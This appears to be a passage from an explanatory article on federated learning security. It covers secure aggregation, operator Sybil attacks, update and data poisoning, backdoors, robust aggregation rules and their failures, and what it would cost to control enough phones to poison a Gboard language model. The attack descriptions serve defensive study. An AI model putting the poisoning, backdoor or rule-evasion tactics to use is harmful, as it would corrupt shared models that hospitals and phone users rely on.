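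An operator is therefore unlikely to recover a photograph from a large modern network, but a hospital that trains a small model can't count on the same protection. This uncertainty has already affected a project in which two Swedish healthcare providers tried to predict which heart-failure patients would need to return to hospital. The data-protection authority concluded that someone might be able to extract sensitive information from each provider's model, and the project did not continue beyond the pilot. The project's model used tables of measurements, like the small model above, and Valadi and colleagues say that their results on images may not apply to such data. They add that Swedish authorities now look more favourably on federated learning, provided that projects assess the specific risks.

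All these tests assumed an honest-but-curious server. A server that departs from the protocol can learn more, for example by altering the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more about the data. Participants can detect some of these alterations by inspecting the model, but few phone owners could do so. In a Google paper, *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), Eichner, Ramage and colleagues accept that a dishonest operator could learn "a great deal" about a person from an individual update.

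### Secure aggregation step by step

The standard answer is to let the server learn only the sum of the updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) proposed a protocol in which every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One member of the pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

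Suppose participants A, B and C hold the private values 4, 7 and 2. A and B agree on the mask 5, A and C on −3, and B and C on 10. In each pair, the participant whose letter comes first adds the mask.

| Participant | Private value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +5 + (−3) | 6 |
| B | 7 | −5 + 10 | 12 |
| C | 2 | −(−3) − 10 | −5 |
| Sum | 13 | 0 | 13 |

The server receives 6, 12 and −5, and their sum is still 13. In a real system, each pair has a separate mask for every parameter. The values are whole numbers, and the arithmetic wraps around at a large number, as hours do on a clock. Since a mask is equally likely to be any number in that range, a masked value reveals nothing about the private value it hides.

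*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes five exchanges between the participants and the server. The participants first publish their public keys, which the server passes on. Each participant in a pair then combines its own private key with the other's public key, and both get the same secret number, which the server cannot calculate. The pair uses this number to generate its masks, so the masks never travel over the network.

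In the second exchange, each participant splits its secrets into pieces and gives one piece to each of the others. A large enough group can put a secret back together, but a smaller group learns nothing. In the third, participants upload their masked updates. In the fourth, the remaining participants check that the server told them all the same thing about who responded. In the fifth, they help the server remove any masks that did not cancel out.

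This last exchange is necessary because phones drop out. If C disappears before sending anything, the server has 6 + 12 = 18 instead of A and B's true sum of 11. The extra 7 comes from the two masks they shared with C, −3 and 10. A and B send the server their pieces of C's secret, and the server uses them to reconstruct the two masks and subtract them.

But C may only have been slow. If its −5 now arrives, the server can use the same two masks to calculate C's private value, −5 − 3 + 10 = 2. Each participant therefore adds a second mask of its own, as *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains. The others reveal only the pairwise masks for a participant that dropped out and only the second mask for one that stayed, so the server never gets both for the same participant.

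Pairing every participant with every other takes a lot of resources in large rounds, and *LightSecAgg* identifies reconstructing missing masks as a major bottleneck. A later version of the pairwise protocol, by Bell and colleagues, pairs each participant with only some of the others. According to Daly and colleagues, this version can handle thousands of phones per round and models with millions of parameters.

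The sum can still reveal one participant's value. An operator that secretly runs A and B knows their values, so it can subtract 4 and 7 from 13 and learn that C holds 2. Eichner and colleagues describe an operator that simulates everyone except one real user and gives each simulated user a value of zero, so the sum equals the real user's value. This is a Sybil attack by the operator, and Daly and colleagues call a scalable defence against it an open problem.

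### A hostile value is hidden too

Suppose C wants to ruin the result and replaces its 2 with −40. After masking, it sends −47, and the sum falls from 13 to −29. The server may notice that the sum looks wrong, but it can't tell who is responsible. In a real system, which uses modular arithmetic, −47 would appear as just another random-looking number. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that this secrecy allows an attacker to submit any false parameters.

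The operator could try to run its checks on the hidden values, but *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is slow. Many robust aggregation rules sort the updates or measure how far apart they are. To compare two hidden numbers, a program has to go through every digit, because stopping at the first difference, as an ordinary program can, would reveal something about the numbers. Sorting requires many of these comparisons.

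Their own protocol avoids the problem by letting the server see every update in plain form. The server discards updates that point in an unusual direction, then proves to the participants that it followed the published rule. This protects hospitals against a server that tampers with the result, but it does not keep their updates private from the server. The researchers say that handling hostile participants, privacy from the server and tampering by the server together was too much for a single article.

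### Proving that a hidden update is within limits

Another approach requires each participant to prove something simple about its update without revealing the update itself. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) combined secure aggregation with proofs that an update is no larger than the operator allows.

For each parameter, the participant sends a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope: the server can't see the value inside, and the participant can't change it later. If w is the change to the parameter and r is the participant's mask, the commitment is

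g^w × h^r

where g and h are public constants. Multiplying all the participants' commitments adds up the exponents and gives g^(Σw) × h^(Σr). The masks cancel out, so Σr is zero, and the server can work out Σw from the remaining g^(Σw) because the sum is a fairly small number.

The participant also attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server verify that w lies in the permitted range without learning anything else about it. The operator can limit the size of every entry or the length of the whole update. For a length limit, the participant proves that the squares of the update's entries add up to less than the permitted total. It must also prove that each entry is small, because the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number and a large entry can appear to have a small square. If it wrapped at 101, for instance, the square of 45 would appear as 5, since 45² = 2,025 = 20 × 101 + 5.

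These proofs take a lot of work. Lycklama and colleagues trained an image classifier with about 273,000 parameters on 48 simulated participants:

| What the participant proves | Time per round | Data sent, compared with no proofs | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (secure aggregation only) | 21 seconds | 1× | 86% |
| Every entry is within the limit | 2,216 seconds (estimated) | 24× | 85% |
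| A random sample of entries is within the limit | 131 seconds | 24× | 85% |
| The update's length is within the limit | 2,250 seconds (estimated) | 36× | 85% |
| The length of a compressed update is within the limit | 208 seconds | 5× | 82% |

Across the four models tested, full proofs made a round 6 to 153 times as long, and the faster versions made it 1.3 to 29 times as long. Sampling works because the server chooses which entries to check only after the participant has committed to all of them. If an attacker exceeds the limit in 0.5% of the entries, checking about 3,700 at random leaves less than a one in 100 million chance of missing every violation. An attacker who can do damage by changing only a handful of entries would probably escape detection.

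Gboard's models are 9 to 23 times as large as this classifier. On the weaker of two test computers, a full proof of length took 514 seconds for 262,000 parameters, and the time rose in proportion to the number of parameters. At that rate, a phone of similar speed would take well over an hour for the smallest Gboard model and about three and a half hours for the largest.

A hostile participant can also disrupt the protocol itself. If the masks do not cancel properly, RoFL abandons the round and tries again with other participants. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) instead removes the offenders and completes the sum. It needs three exchanges with the server, while ACORN-robust, an earlier system with the same ability, usually needs 9 to 13. More exchanges give phones more chances to drop out, so the server has to wait longer each time. In simulations with 1,000 participants,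 Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds and ACORN-robust took at least 203 to 341. However, the largest update in these tests had about 16,000 entries, roughly 1/150 the size of the smallest Gboard model.

Checking takes less computation with two servers. In *PRECAD* (2021), each participant splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each server. The servers can check together that the update is within the cap, although neither can read it. If they shared the parts they received, they could read the update, so they should belong to organisations that don't trust each other. Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that such arrangements had proved hard to set up.

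Even a perfect proof doesn't show whether an update is honest. If the operator in the earlier example allows values from −10 to 10, C can still send −10 instead of 2 and reduce the sum from 13 to 1. Lycklama and colleagues found that size limits stopped one participant from replacing the model in a single round, but were much less effective against backdoors tied to rare inputs.

### Differential privacy against poisoning

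Differential privacy was meant to protect participants, but it also limits what they can do to the model. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, worked out how far this goes. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one participant's contribution, and let M be the training procedure, including its cap and noise. For any set E of possible finished models, the guarantee is

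Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D) ∈ E] + δ

Here Pr means probability, ε (epsilon) measures how much one participant can affect the result, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. E could be the set of all models that contain a particular backdoor. If ε is 1 and training without an attacker would produce such a model 0.1% of the time, one hostile participant can raise this to at most about 0.27%, whatever it sends.

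With k hostile participants, e^ε becomes e^(kε). In the same example, five of them could raise the probability to about 15%. With seven, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it no longer restricts the probability.

The guarantee weakens because hostile participants can all push in the same direction while the amount of noise stays the same. On Gboard, the noise has a standard deviation of seven times the cap, so one phone at the cap can shift the sum by a seventh of a standard deviation, seven phones by one, and 70 phones by ten. Hostile participants also gain by pushing in the same direction every round, because random noise partly cancels out over time.

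Xie and colleagues also calculated how many hostile participants a classifier can tolerate before its answer to a given question might change. Let F_A be its confidence in its preferred answer and F_B its confidence in the runner-up, both averaged over the random noise in training. The answer is safe against any number of hostile participants below

K = (1/2ε) × ln[(F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ)]

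When δ is negligible, K is ln(F_A/F_B)/(2ε). With confidences of 0.9 and 0.05 and an ε of 1, K is about 1.4, so the answer is safe against one hostile participant. Reducing ε to 0.1 would make it safe against 14 if the confidences stayed the same. But a smaller ε requires more noise, which lowers the model's confidence in its answers. If the confidences moved to 0.5 and 0.3 at an ε of 0.1, the answer would be safe against only two. In tests on images and tweets, Xie and colleagues likewise found that moderately strong privacy helped, but very strong privacy could reduce the number of attackers a model was certain to withstand. Greater differences among the participants' data also reduced that number.

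These are worst-case limits, and real attacks may achieve much less, but the limits are far too weak to rule out an attack by a botnet. Daly and colleagues report values of ε from 0.994 to 13.69 for more than thirty Gboard models. At 13.69, e^ε is about 880,000, so the formula would allow even a single phone to raise the probability of an outcome from one in a million to about 88%.

The calculation also assumes that a trusted server applies the cap. On Gboard the phones apply it, so a hostile phone can skip it. A server that sees each update can apply the cap again, but secure aggregation hides individual updates, so the server would need a proof like RoFL's that each one is within the cap.

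In a federation of four hospitals, enough noise to hide one hospital's whole contribution would also hide much of what the others contribute. Xie and colleagues consider it more suitable for institutions to protect individual records instead, which each hospital does by adding noise during its own training. This limits the effect of a few mislabelled records, but an intruder who replaces the hospital's update can leave out the noise.

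## Can a safer way of averaging keep hostile updates out?

An operator that can see the individual updates can replace the average with a robust aggregation rule, which limits how far a single extreme value can pull the result. In the earlier example, nine honest hospitals sent +1 for a parameter and an intruder sent −19, which made the average −1. The rules below give every participant the same weight, so nobody gains influence by exaggerating how many examples they hold.

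### Median, trimmed mean, Krum and caps

The median handles each parameter separately. The server sorts the participants' values and takes the middle one, or the average of the two middle ones if their number is even. With n participants, the new value of parameter k is

G_t[k] = G_(t−1)[k] + median(Δ_1[k], …, Δ_n[k])

In the example, both middle values are 1, so the median is 1. It would still be 1 if four of the ten hospitals sent −19. If five did, the middle values would be −19 and 1, and the median would be −9.

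Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both the median and the trimmed mean. For a trimmed mean, the server removes the largest and smallest values of each parameter, a share β at each end, and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = (sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2β)n)

With β = 0.1, the server drops the −19 and one of the +1s, and the other eight average 1. But the operator has to guess the number of attackers in advance. If two hospitals sent −19 and β were still 0.1, one −19 would remain and the average would be (7 − 19)/8 = −1.5.

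Krum, a rule by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates. Two attackers working together can defeat the obvious way to do this, which is to pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose eight hospitals send +1, one attacker sends −17 and another sends −1. The second attacker's update equals the average, −1, so it is picked, with a total of 288 against 328 for each honest hospital.

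Krum therefore counts only near neighbours. If f is the number of hostile participants the operator wants to withstand, each update gets the score

s(i) = Σ_(j in N_i) ‖Δ_i − Δ_j‖²

where N_i is the set of the n − f − 2 updates closest to Δ_i. The server uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. In the example with two attackers, each honest hospital has at least six others that sent the same value, so its score is 0, while the attacker at −1 scores 24.

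The proof for Krum requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of participants and f is the number of attackers among them. It therefore covers a group of ten hospitals with up to three attackers, but not a group of four with even one. The proof also assumes that all honest updates are random draws from the same distribution, which is not true of hospitals with different patients. With phones, the amount of computation is also a problem, because Krum compares every pair of updates, and 6,500 phones make about 21 million pairs.

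A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. It usually works better in practice, but nobody had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. An adjusted version in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) works whenever fewer than half the participants are hostile, so it can tolerate one attacker in a group of four.

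The guarantee can be weak in such a small group, though. For a similar adjustment of Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that the squared distance between the result and the honest average is at most 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the honest updates' mean squared distance from that average. With one attacker among four participants (f = 1, n = 4), this factor is 9. The bound therefore allows the result to be three times as far from the honest average as a typical honest update.

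Capping keeps the average but limits the length of each update, as Gboard's phones do for privacy:

G_t = G_(t−1) + (1/n) Σ Δ_i × min(1, C/‖Δ_i‖)

For a single parameter and a cap C of 2, the −19 becomes −2 and the honest values do not change, so the result is (9 − 2)/10 = 0.7. Here the server applies the cap itself, so a hostile participant cannot skip it. But a cap does not stop a large minority of hostile participants. If four of the ten hospitals sent −19, the result would be (6 − 8)/10 = −0.2, and the parameter would move the wrong way.

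### The specialist hospital

Now suppose one of the nine honest hospitals treats a rare cancer and sends +5 instead of +1. The average of the honest updates rises to 13/9, or about 1.44, but the median stays at 1. The model learns nothing about this parameter from the rare-cancer patients, whom no other hospital treats.

The other rules do little better. The trimmed mean drops the +5 along with the −19 and gives 1, and Krum picks one of the +1s. The cap reduces the specialist's +5 to +2, which cancels the intruder's −2 and leaves an average of 8/10 = 0.8.

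The server cannot know that the 5 is honest. An intruder at an ordinary hospital could send the same number, and the server would receive the same list of values. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) concludes that it is "impossible for the server to distinguish between the two situations".

Robust rules can therefore harm a model even when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 20 honest participants who held different digits, some much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90% and the median 80.36%. The models trained with Krum and the median learned the two or three most common digits and largely ignored the rest. When all participants had similar data, both rules scored nearly 98%.

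The researchers then designed an attack that exploits this weakness, in which hostile participants copy one honest participant's update. No filter can recognise the copies as false, because they are identical to a genuine update. The copies make that participant's data count several times. When 5 of 25 participants were hostile and each participant held different digits, accuracy was 92.73% under plain averaging, 64.27% with the median and 37.33% with Krum.

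Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a remedy called bucketing. The server puts the updates into random groups, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. The group averages differ less than the original updates, so the rule ignores fewer honest participants. In groups of two, bucketing raised the median's accuracy under the copying attack to 78.60% and Krum's to 53.15%. However, one hostile update corrupts its whole group's average, so the share of bad values can double.

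Centred clipping worked better. It caps how far each update can be from the previous round's result, instead of capping the update's total length, and it reached 91.53% under the same attack without bucketing. The operator has to choose the cap, and the right size depends on how much honest updates differ.

### What no rule can do

A small example shows why some error is unavoidable. Suppose eight hospitals send +1, one sends +5 and one sends −3, and the operator knows that at most one of them is hostile. If the hospital that sent −3 is hostile, the honest average is 13/9, or 1.44. If the hospital that sent +5 is hostile, the honest average is 5/9, or 0.56. Any rule must give the same answer in both cases, because the numbers are the same. The safest answer is 1, which is wrong by 0.44 in either case.

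The unavoidable error grows with the number of possible attackers. If two of ten hospitals send +5, two send −3 and the other six send +1, and either outlying pair may be hostile, the honest average is 0 or 2. The safest answer is 1, which is wrong by 1 in either case. The error also grows as honest updates differ more from one another. With only one outlier on each side, either of which may be hostile, and the other eight hospitals at +1, the error is 0.44 when the outliers are +5 and −3, and 0.89 when they are +9 and −7.

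Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let δ be the hostile share of participants, and let ζ² be an upper bound on the mean squared distance between the honest participants' gradients and their average. For any training algorithm, there are cases where the finished model's error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least an amount proportional to δζ². Training for longer doesn't help, because it doesn't show which participants are honest.

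Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, used a more realistic measure of heterogeneity, in which honest participants may disagree more when the average gradient is large:

mean of ‖g_i − g‖² ≤ ζ² + B²‖g‖²

Here g_i is an honest participant's gradient, g is the honest average, and B measures how fast the disagreement grows. They proved that an algorithm can guarantee a limited error only if

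f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

and that even then, the guaranteed limit on the error cannot be lower than

(1/8μ) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f) × ζ²

where μ measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values.

Hostile participants must make up less than half of the total if B is 0, which is the traditional limit, and less than a third if B is 1. If B² is 2 or more, no rule can guarantee anything against one hostile hospital in a federation of four. The error also rises steeply as the hostile share approaches the limit. With ten participants and B = 1, the fraction in the middle of the second formula is 1/7 for one attacker and 3 for three attackers, 21 times as large.

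These are worst cases, so a particular federation may do much better. But Allouah and colleagues also saw rules fail in practice when well under half of the participants were hostile. They trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest participants, each holding images of only one digit, and added between one and nine hostile ones. They tested Krum, the trimmed mean and two kinds of median, first blending each update with its nearest neighbours to make the rules more robust. All four failed once more than a quarter of the participants were hostile.

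Similar data reduce the error but do not remove it. Yin and colleagues showed that, for a broad class of simple models, no algorithm can achieve an error below roughly

α/√m + 1/√(nm)

when all the data come from the same source, α is the hostile share and each of the n participants has m examples. Recruiting more participants shrinks only the second term. If the hostile share stays the same, the first term shrinks only when each participant has more data.

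A model large enough to fit everyone's data perfectly can avoid the limit that applies when participants have different data. All honest gradients then shrink to zero as training finishes, so a hostile update stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that this holds in most realistic settings. It seems unlikely to hold for Gboard, because a model with a few million parameters can't fit everything that millions of people type.

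### Staying inside the rule

An attacker who knows the rule can shift the result without sending an extreme value. Suppose nine honest hospitals send 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and so on up to 1.8. Their median is 1. If an intruder at a tenth hospital sends −19, the median falls to 0.9. It falls by the same amount if the intruder sends 0.3, which is within the honest range. Three such intruders would lower the median to 0.7.

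The shift is small, but an attacker can make it in every parameter and repeat it in every round. Honest participants will partly correct it in later rounds, so the attacker has to keep pushing in the same direction.

Rules that measure the distance between updates, such as Krum, can also miss a large change to a single parameter. If two honest updates differ by 0.01 in each of a million parameters, the distance between them is 10. An update that matches one of them except in a single parameter, where it differs by 10, is also at a distance of 10 from it. Krum would treat the two differences alike, although the single large change may do much more harm.

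Limiting how far the result can be from the honest average also doesn't guarantee that it points in the right direction. Late in training, the honest average is close to zero while the individual updates still differ, so a result within that limit may point the opposite way.

The attacker does need some idea of how much honest updates vary, which a hospital can estimate from its own data.

### A benchmark of 17 defences

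Most defences look good in the papers that introduce them. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 defences against 15 attacks under the same conditions. Its 2,040 combinations covered two image collections (handwritten digits and small colour photographs), two training methods, and data that was either similar or uneven across participants.

The table shows some of their results for handwritten digits when participants sent one gradient step per round. Accuracy is averaged over eight kinds of update poisoning. The success rate is averaged over seven attacks, mostly backdoors, that aim at particular wrong answers. Without an attack, accuracy averaged 96.9% across the defences on similar data and 93.7% on uneven data.

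| Rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, uneven data | Attack success, similar data | Attack success, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2% | 47.0% | 77.7% | 62.5% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 21.1% | 39.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 74.7% | 58.4% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 11.7% | 39.0% |
| Cap on length | 82.6% | 61.8% | 78.0% | 65.0% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 20.1% | 20.4% |

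The median worked well against update poisoning when participants had similar data, but on uneven data it was only about five points better than plain averaging. On similar data, Krum blocked most targeted attacks but did not improve accuracy under update poisoning, while the cap improved accuracy but did not block most targeted attacks. Only FLTrust, which relies on trusted data held by the server, did well in all four columns. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there are "almost no robust defense methods" for uneven data.

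The benchmark results also contradict some earlier claims. Bucketing combined with Krum did worse than plain averaging, with an accuracy of 52.1% on similar data and 26.4% on uneven data. Centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues strongly recommended, was about as good as plain averaging. The two studies used different settings, and bucketing does worse when there are many attackers. Still, an operator can't assume that either method will work in a new system.

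Two simple attacks, sending random noise and reversing the sign of an honest update, were among the most damaging kinds of update poisoning when results were averaged over the defences. In a further test with 50 participants, accuracy fell by about 35% with Krum and about 1% with FLTrust as the number of attackers rose from 5 to 24.

### Attackers who never communicate

Many of the strongest attacks in such tests assume that hostile participants share information and agree on what to send. The attack in *XFED* drops this assumption. Each hostile participant sees only its own data and the shared models it receives, and knows nothing about the server's rule for combining updates. It uses the changes between successive models to estimate how much variation the server tolerates, then moves its update in a harmful direction by about that much.

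The researchers tested the attack on six datasets with 20% of participants hostile. The table gives results for two of these, handwritten digits spread evenly over 100 participants and phone-sensor data from 30 real people, used to recognise physical activities. Losses are in percentage points and are for the stronger of the attack's two versions.

| Rule | Digits: accuracy without attack | Digits: loss | Activities: accuracy without attack | Activities: loss |
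|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.0% | 81.4 | 97.0% | 60.1 |
| Median | 94.6% | 12.2 | 94.3% | 12.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7% | 15.2 | 96.8% | 15.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6% | 12.5 | 96.5% | 10.5 |
| FLAME | 93.3% | 79.2 | 94.9% | 56.2 |
| FLTrust | 95.5% | 7.4 | 96.1% | 1.8 |

FLAME, which removes unusual updates, caps the rest and adds noise, was one of the best defences in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. It was nearly useless against this attack because the hostile updates did not look unusual. Older, simpler rules worked better. FLAME and four other defences failed on the digits when only 5% of participants were hostile.

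The researchers also simulated a phone system in which the server picked 500 of 50,000 participants each round. Plain averaging lost 60.9 points, the median lost 14.4 and FLTrust lost 1.8.

Attackers who don't coordinate still have to infect the devices, and *XFED* calculates that 20% of a million participants is 200,000 devices. The paper rejects the view of Shejwalkar and colleagues that plain averaging is good enough for real systems. Its results show that plain averaging fails when a fifth of participants are hostile, but they can't show that an attacker could control that many.

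### Trusted data on the server

FLTrust did best in both studies because the server has something to compare the updates with. In each round, the server trains on a small dataset of its own and obtains an update, Δ_0. It then gives each participant the weight

S_i = max(0, cos θ_i)

where θ_i is the angle between Δ_i and Δ_0. An update that points the same way as the server's gets a weight of 1, one at 60 degrees gets 0.5, and one at 90 degrees or more gets nothing. The server also rescales every update to the length of its own before taking the weighted average.

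In the hospital example, if the server's own update is +1, the −19 gets no weight. The specialist's +5 gets full weight but is scaled down to +1. In a real model with many parameters, the specialist's update would probably also differ in direction from the server's and lose weight, unless the trusted data included similar patients.

The choice of trusted data therefore strongly affects accuracy, both with and without an attack. *XFED* tested this on shopping records with 100 classes of customer, using 100 trusted examples. When no class made up more than 10% of the examples, the model reached 73.9% accuracy without an attack and lost 8.8 points under attack. When one class made up 70%, the model reached 61.9% without an attack and lost 14.8 points under attack.

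*XFED* recommends FLTrust to operators that can collect a small trusted dataset, and Multi-Krum to others if they expect fewer than 20% of participants to be hostile. Hospitals could agree on a set of de-identified scans as their trusted dataset. Collecting one for a keyboard is harder, because public text doesn't resemble what people type. Rules that compare updates also require access to each one, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents.

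### Checks after the averaging

The operator can test the shared model on trusted data after each round and reject any round that makes the model worse, whichever averaging rule it uses. This catches crude attacks, even when secure aggregation hides the updates. But as in the green cars example, the test can miss harm to a small group, such as patients with a rare tumour.

Testing each important group separately would reveal this, but only for groups the operator has thought of. Hospitals can help by testing the model on their own patients. A specialist hospital, for example, would soon notice that the model fails on its rare cases. However, a hostile hospital could report false results to get a good round rejected.

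Releasing a model in stages works best when users notice a fault quickly. Suppose a backdoor in a keyboard model responds to a phrase that occurs once in a million sentences, and the first group of users types 100,000 sentences. The phrase then has only about a 10% chance of appearing, and the person who types it may not recognise the odd suggestion as a fault. Doctors may not learn for months that a medical model missed a tumour.

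Once the operator has identified a hostile participant, it can try to remove that participant's influence. Simply subtracting that participant's past updates from the model gives the wrong result, because honest participants computed their later updates from a model that already included the hostile ones.

Subtracting an intruder's past contribution from the model can overcorrect, because later honest updates may have already repaired part of the damage. Suppose a parameter starts at 0 and should be 1, and each honest hospital's update moves it half of the remaining distance. In round 1, nine honest hospitals send +0.5 and the intruder sends −9.5, so plain averaging moves the parameter to −0.5. The operator then excludes the intruder, and in round 2 the other nine send +0.75, which brings the parameter to 0.25. Subtracting the intruder's −0.95 contribution to the first average now gives 1.2,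 whereas training without the intruder would have given 0.75 after two rounds.

Retraining from a version saved before the attack avoids this error. Hospitals can usually repeat the lost work, since they still have their records, but phones may have deleted the examples they trained on. The operator also seldom knows which phones were hostile, so the same phones could take part in the retraining.

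## How large is the danger in deployed systems?

Most tests of poisoning give the attacker far more participants than anyone is likely to control in a large phone system. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, researchers assume that up to 25% of participants are hostile in published work on attacks, and up to 50% in published work on defences. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be about 250 million phones. In their 2021 study, Shejwalkar and colleagues used much smaller shares and concluded that even simple systems are hard to poison.

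### The case that attackers are too few

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically poison the data on at most 0.1% of phones or the updates from at most 0.01% of phones. They based these limits on surveys and discussions among specialists, not on counts of infected phones. Update poisoning has the lower limit because it requires control of the training software. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and break their protections, rent a botnet with administrator access, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would also have to evade Android's malware scanner and its checks for modified devices, and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working whenever the app or its training tasks changed.

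The researchers tried these shares under plain averaging on three public datasets:

| Data | Participants | Chosen per round | Accuracy without attack | 0.1% poison their data | 0.01% poison their updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

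These figures come from the paper's introduction. For the handwritten characters, the results section gives a loss of about 5 points from data poisoning (not 2) and 2 points from update poisoning (not 10). The model does not collapse in either version, although earlier work had argued that a single hostile participant could prevent it from learning at all.

The experiments favoured the data poisoners, each of whom trained on 20,000 mislabelled characters, while an honest participant had about 20 examples. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how much data one participant can use. When they allowed each poisoner 100 times as much data as the average honest participant, small shares of poisoners had almost no effect under robust aggregation rules. Under plain averaging, the effect depended on the dataset.

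Simple defences also worked well against update poisoning. Accuracy fell by less than one point in most tests with Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean or a cap on the length of updates, even when 1% of participants were hostile. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% hostile, accuracy fell by less than five points with the cap and did not fall with the other two rules. The researchers favour the cap because it needs far less computation than Multi-Krum.

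Their test with 50 simulated institutions, described earlier, covered only data poisoning, which had no effect.

### What 0.01% means in one round

A hostile share of 0.01% is hard to simulate with so few participants. It amounts to 3.4 of the 34,000 participants in the character test, half a participant in the shopping test and a tenth of one in the photograph test. The paper does not explain how the researchers handled these fractions. If they rounded up to one attacker, the hostile share was 0.02% for shopping records and 0.1% for photographs. If they made each chosen participant hostile with a probability of 0.01%, the server would have received, over the whole of training, an average of 2.5 hostile updates in each of the character and photograph tests and 1.25 in the shopping test.

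On that second reading, an attacker appeared in the character test about once every 200 rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues say plain averaging did so well because attackers appeared so rarely. Yet a single appearance should be enough to ruin the model, because nothing limits the size of the attacker's update. The same researchers suggest multiplying the update by 10^20, and observe that the model stops learning as soon as the server chooses one attacker who does this.

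Each score is the best accuracy the model reached in any round, which may explain why the scores are high. A model that reached 73% before the first attack and was useless afterwards would still score 73%. This measure is fair for an operator that tests the model after every round and keeps the best version, but it is of little use for judging the risk to one that releases the last version.

Gboard's rounds are also much larger. With 6,500 phones in each, 0.01% is 0.65 hostile phones per round on average. The chance that a round contains at least one is

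1 − (1 − 0.0001)^6,500 ≈ 48%

An attacker would therefore get into about every second round instead of every 200th. Shejwalkar and colleagues saw the same effect in their tests, where choosing more participants per round strengthened update poisoning under plain averaging but otherwise made no noticeable difference. Their finding that plain averaging is safe at 0.01% may hold for rounds of 50 participants, but it can't hold for rounds of 6,500 unless something limits the updates.

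Large rounds help the operator when it enforces a cap on the length of each update. Google's *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) states that all new training of language models for Gboard's features must use differential privacy, which includes a cap. *Efficient Language Model Architectures for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) reports a cap of 5.0 for 3,000 rounds of training on English-language phones. Xu and colleagues had arrived at the same value for British English by estimating the median length of the phones' updates.

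A hostile phone that obeys such a cap can shift the model about as much as a typical honest phone. Hostile phones can all push in one direction while honest updates partly cancel out, but if 0.01% of phones are hostile, the honest ones outnumber them by almost 10,000 to one. Large rounds make the hostile share more predictable. If 1% of all phones were hostile, a round of 50 would include two or more about 9% of the time, making up at least 4% of the round. In a round of 6,500, the share would nearly always be between 0.7% and 1.3%.

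Gboard has the defence that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend, a cap on the size of each update, although Google introduced it for privacy. But the phones apply the cap themselves, so the paper's result holds for Gboard only if the server also enforces the cap.

It also covers only untargeted attacks. In the Reddit experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, eight hostile participants out of about 83,000 (just under 0.01%) were enough to make a backdoor work half the time under plain averaging. That share is within the limit that sceptics consider realistic. Data poisoning needed at least 400 participants, or about 0.5%, which is above the sceptics' limit of 0.1%.

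Daly and colleagues describe a 2026 redesign by Google in which phones upload data instead of updates. Someone who controls a phone can still invent the data but can no longer replace the update, so the estimate for data poisoning is the relevant one for Gboard models trained this way.

### What a hostile share costs

One ten-thousandth of a billion phones is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each. But Google trains a separate Gboard model for each language and region, and an attacker needs only a share of the phones that train the chosen one. Xu and colleagues estimated these populations at 0.83 million for European Portuguese and 16.6 million for Brazilian Portuguese. The phones for a 0.01% share would cost much less than the estimate for all of Gboard suggests:

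| Target | Phones for a 0.01% share | Cost at $25 each | Phones for a 1% share | Cost at $25 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Portuguese | 83 | $2,075 | 8,300 | $207,500 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 1,660 | $41,500 | 166,000 | $4.15 million |

These sums leave out the cost of engineers and of getting past Google's device checks, but they show that the price of phones alone would not protect a model for a smaller language. The XCPE botnet, with more than 1.3 million devices, was larger than the European Portuguese device population, though nearly all its devices were TV boxes.

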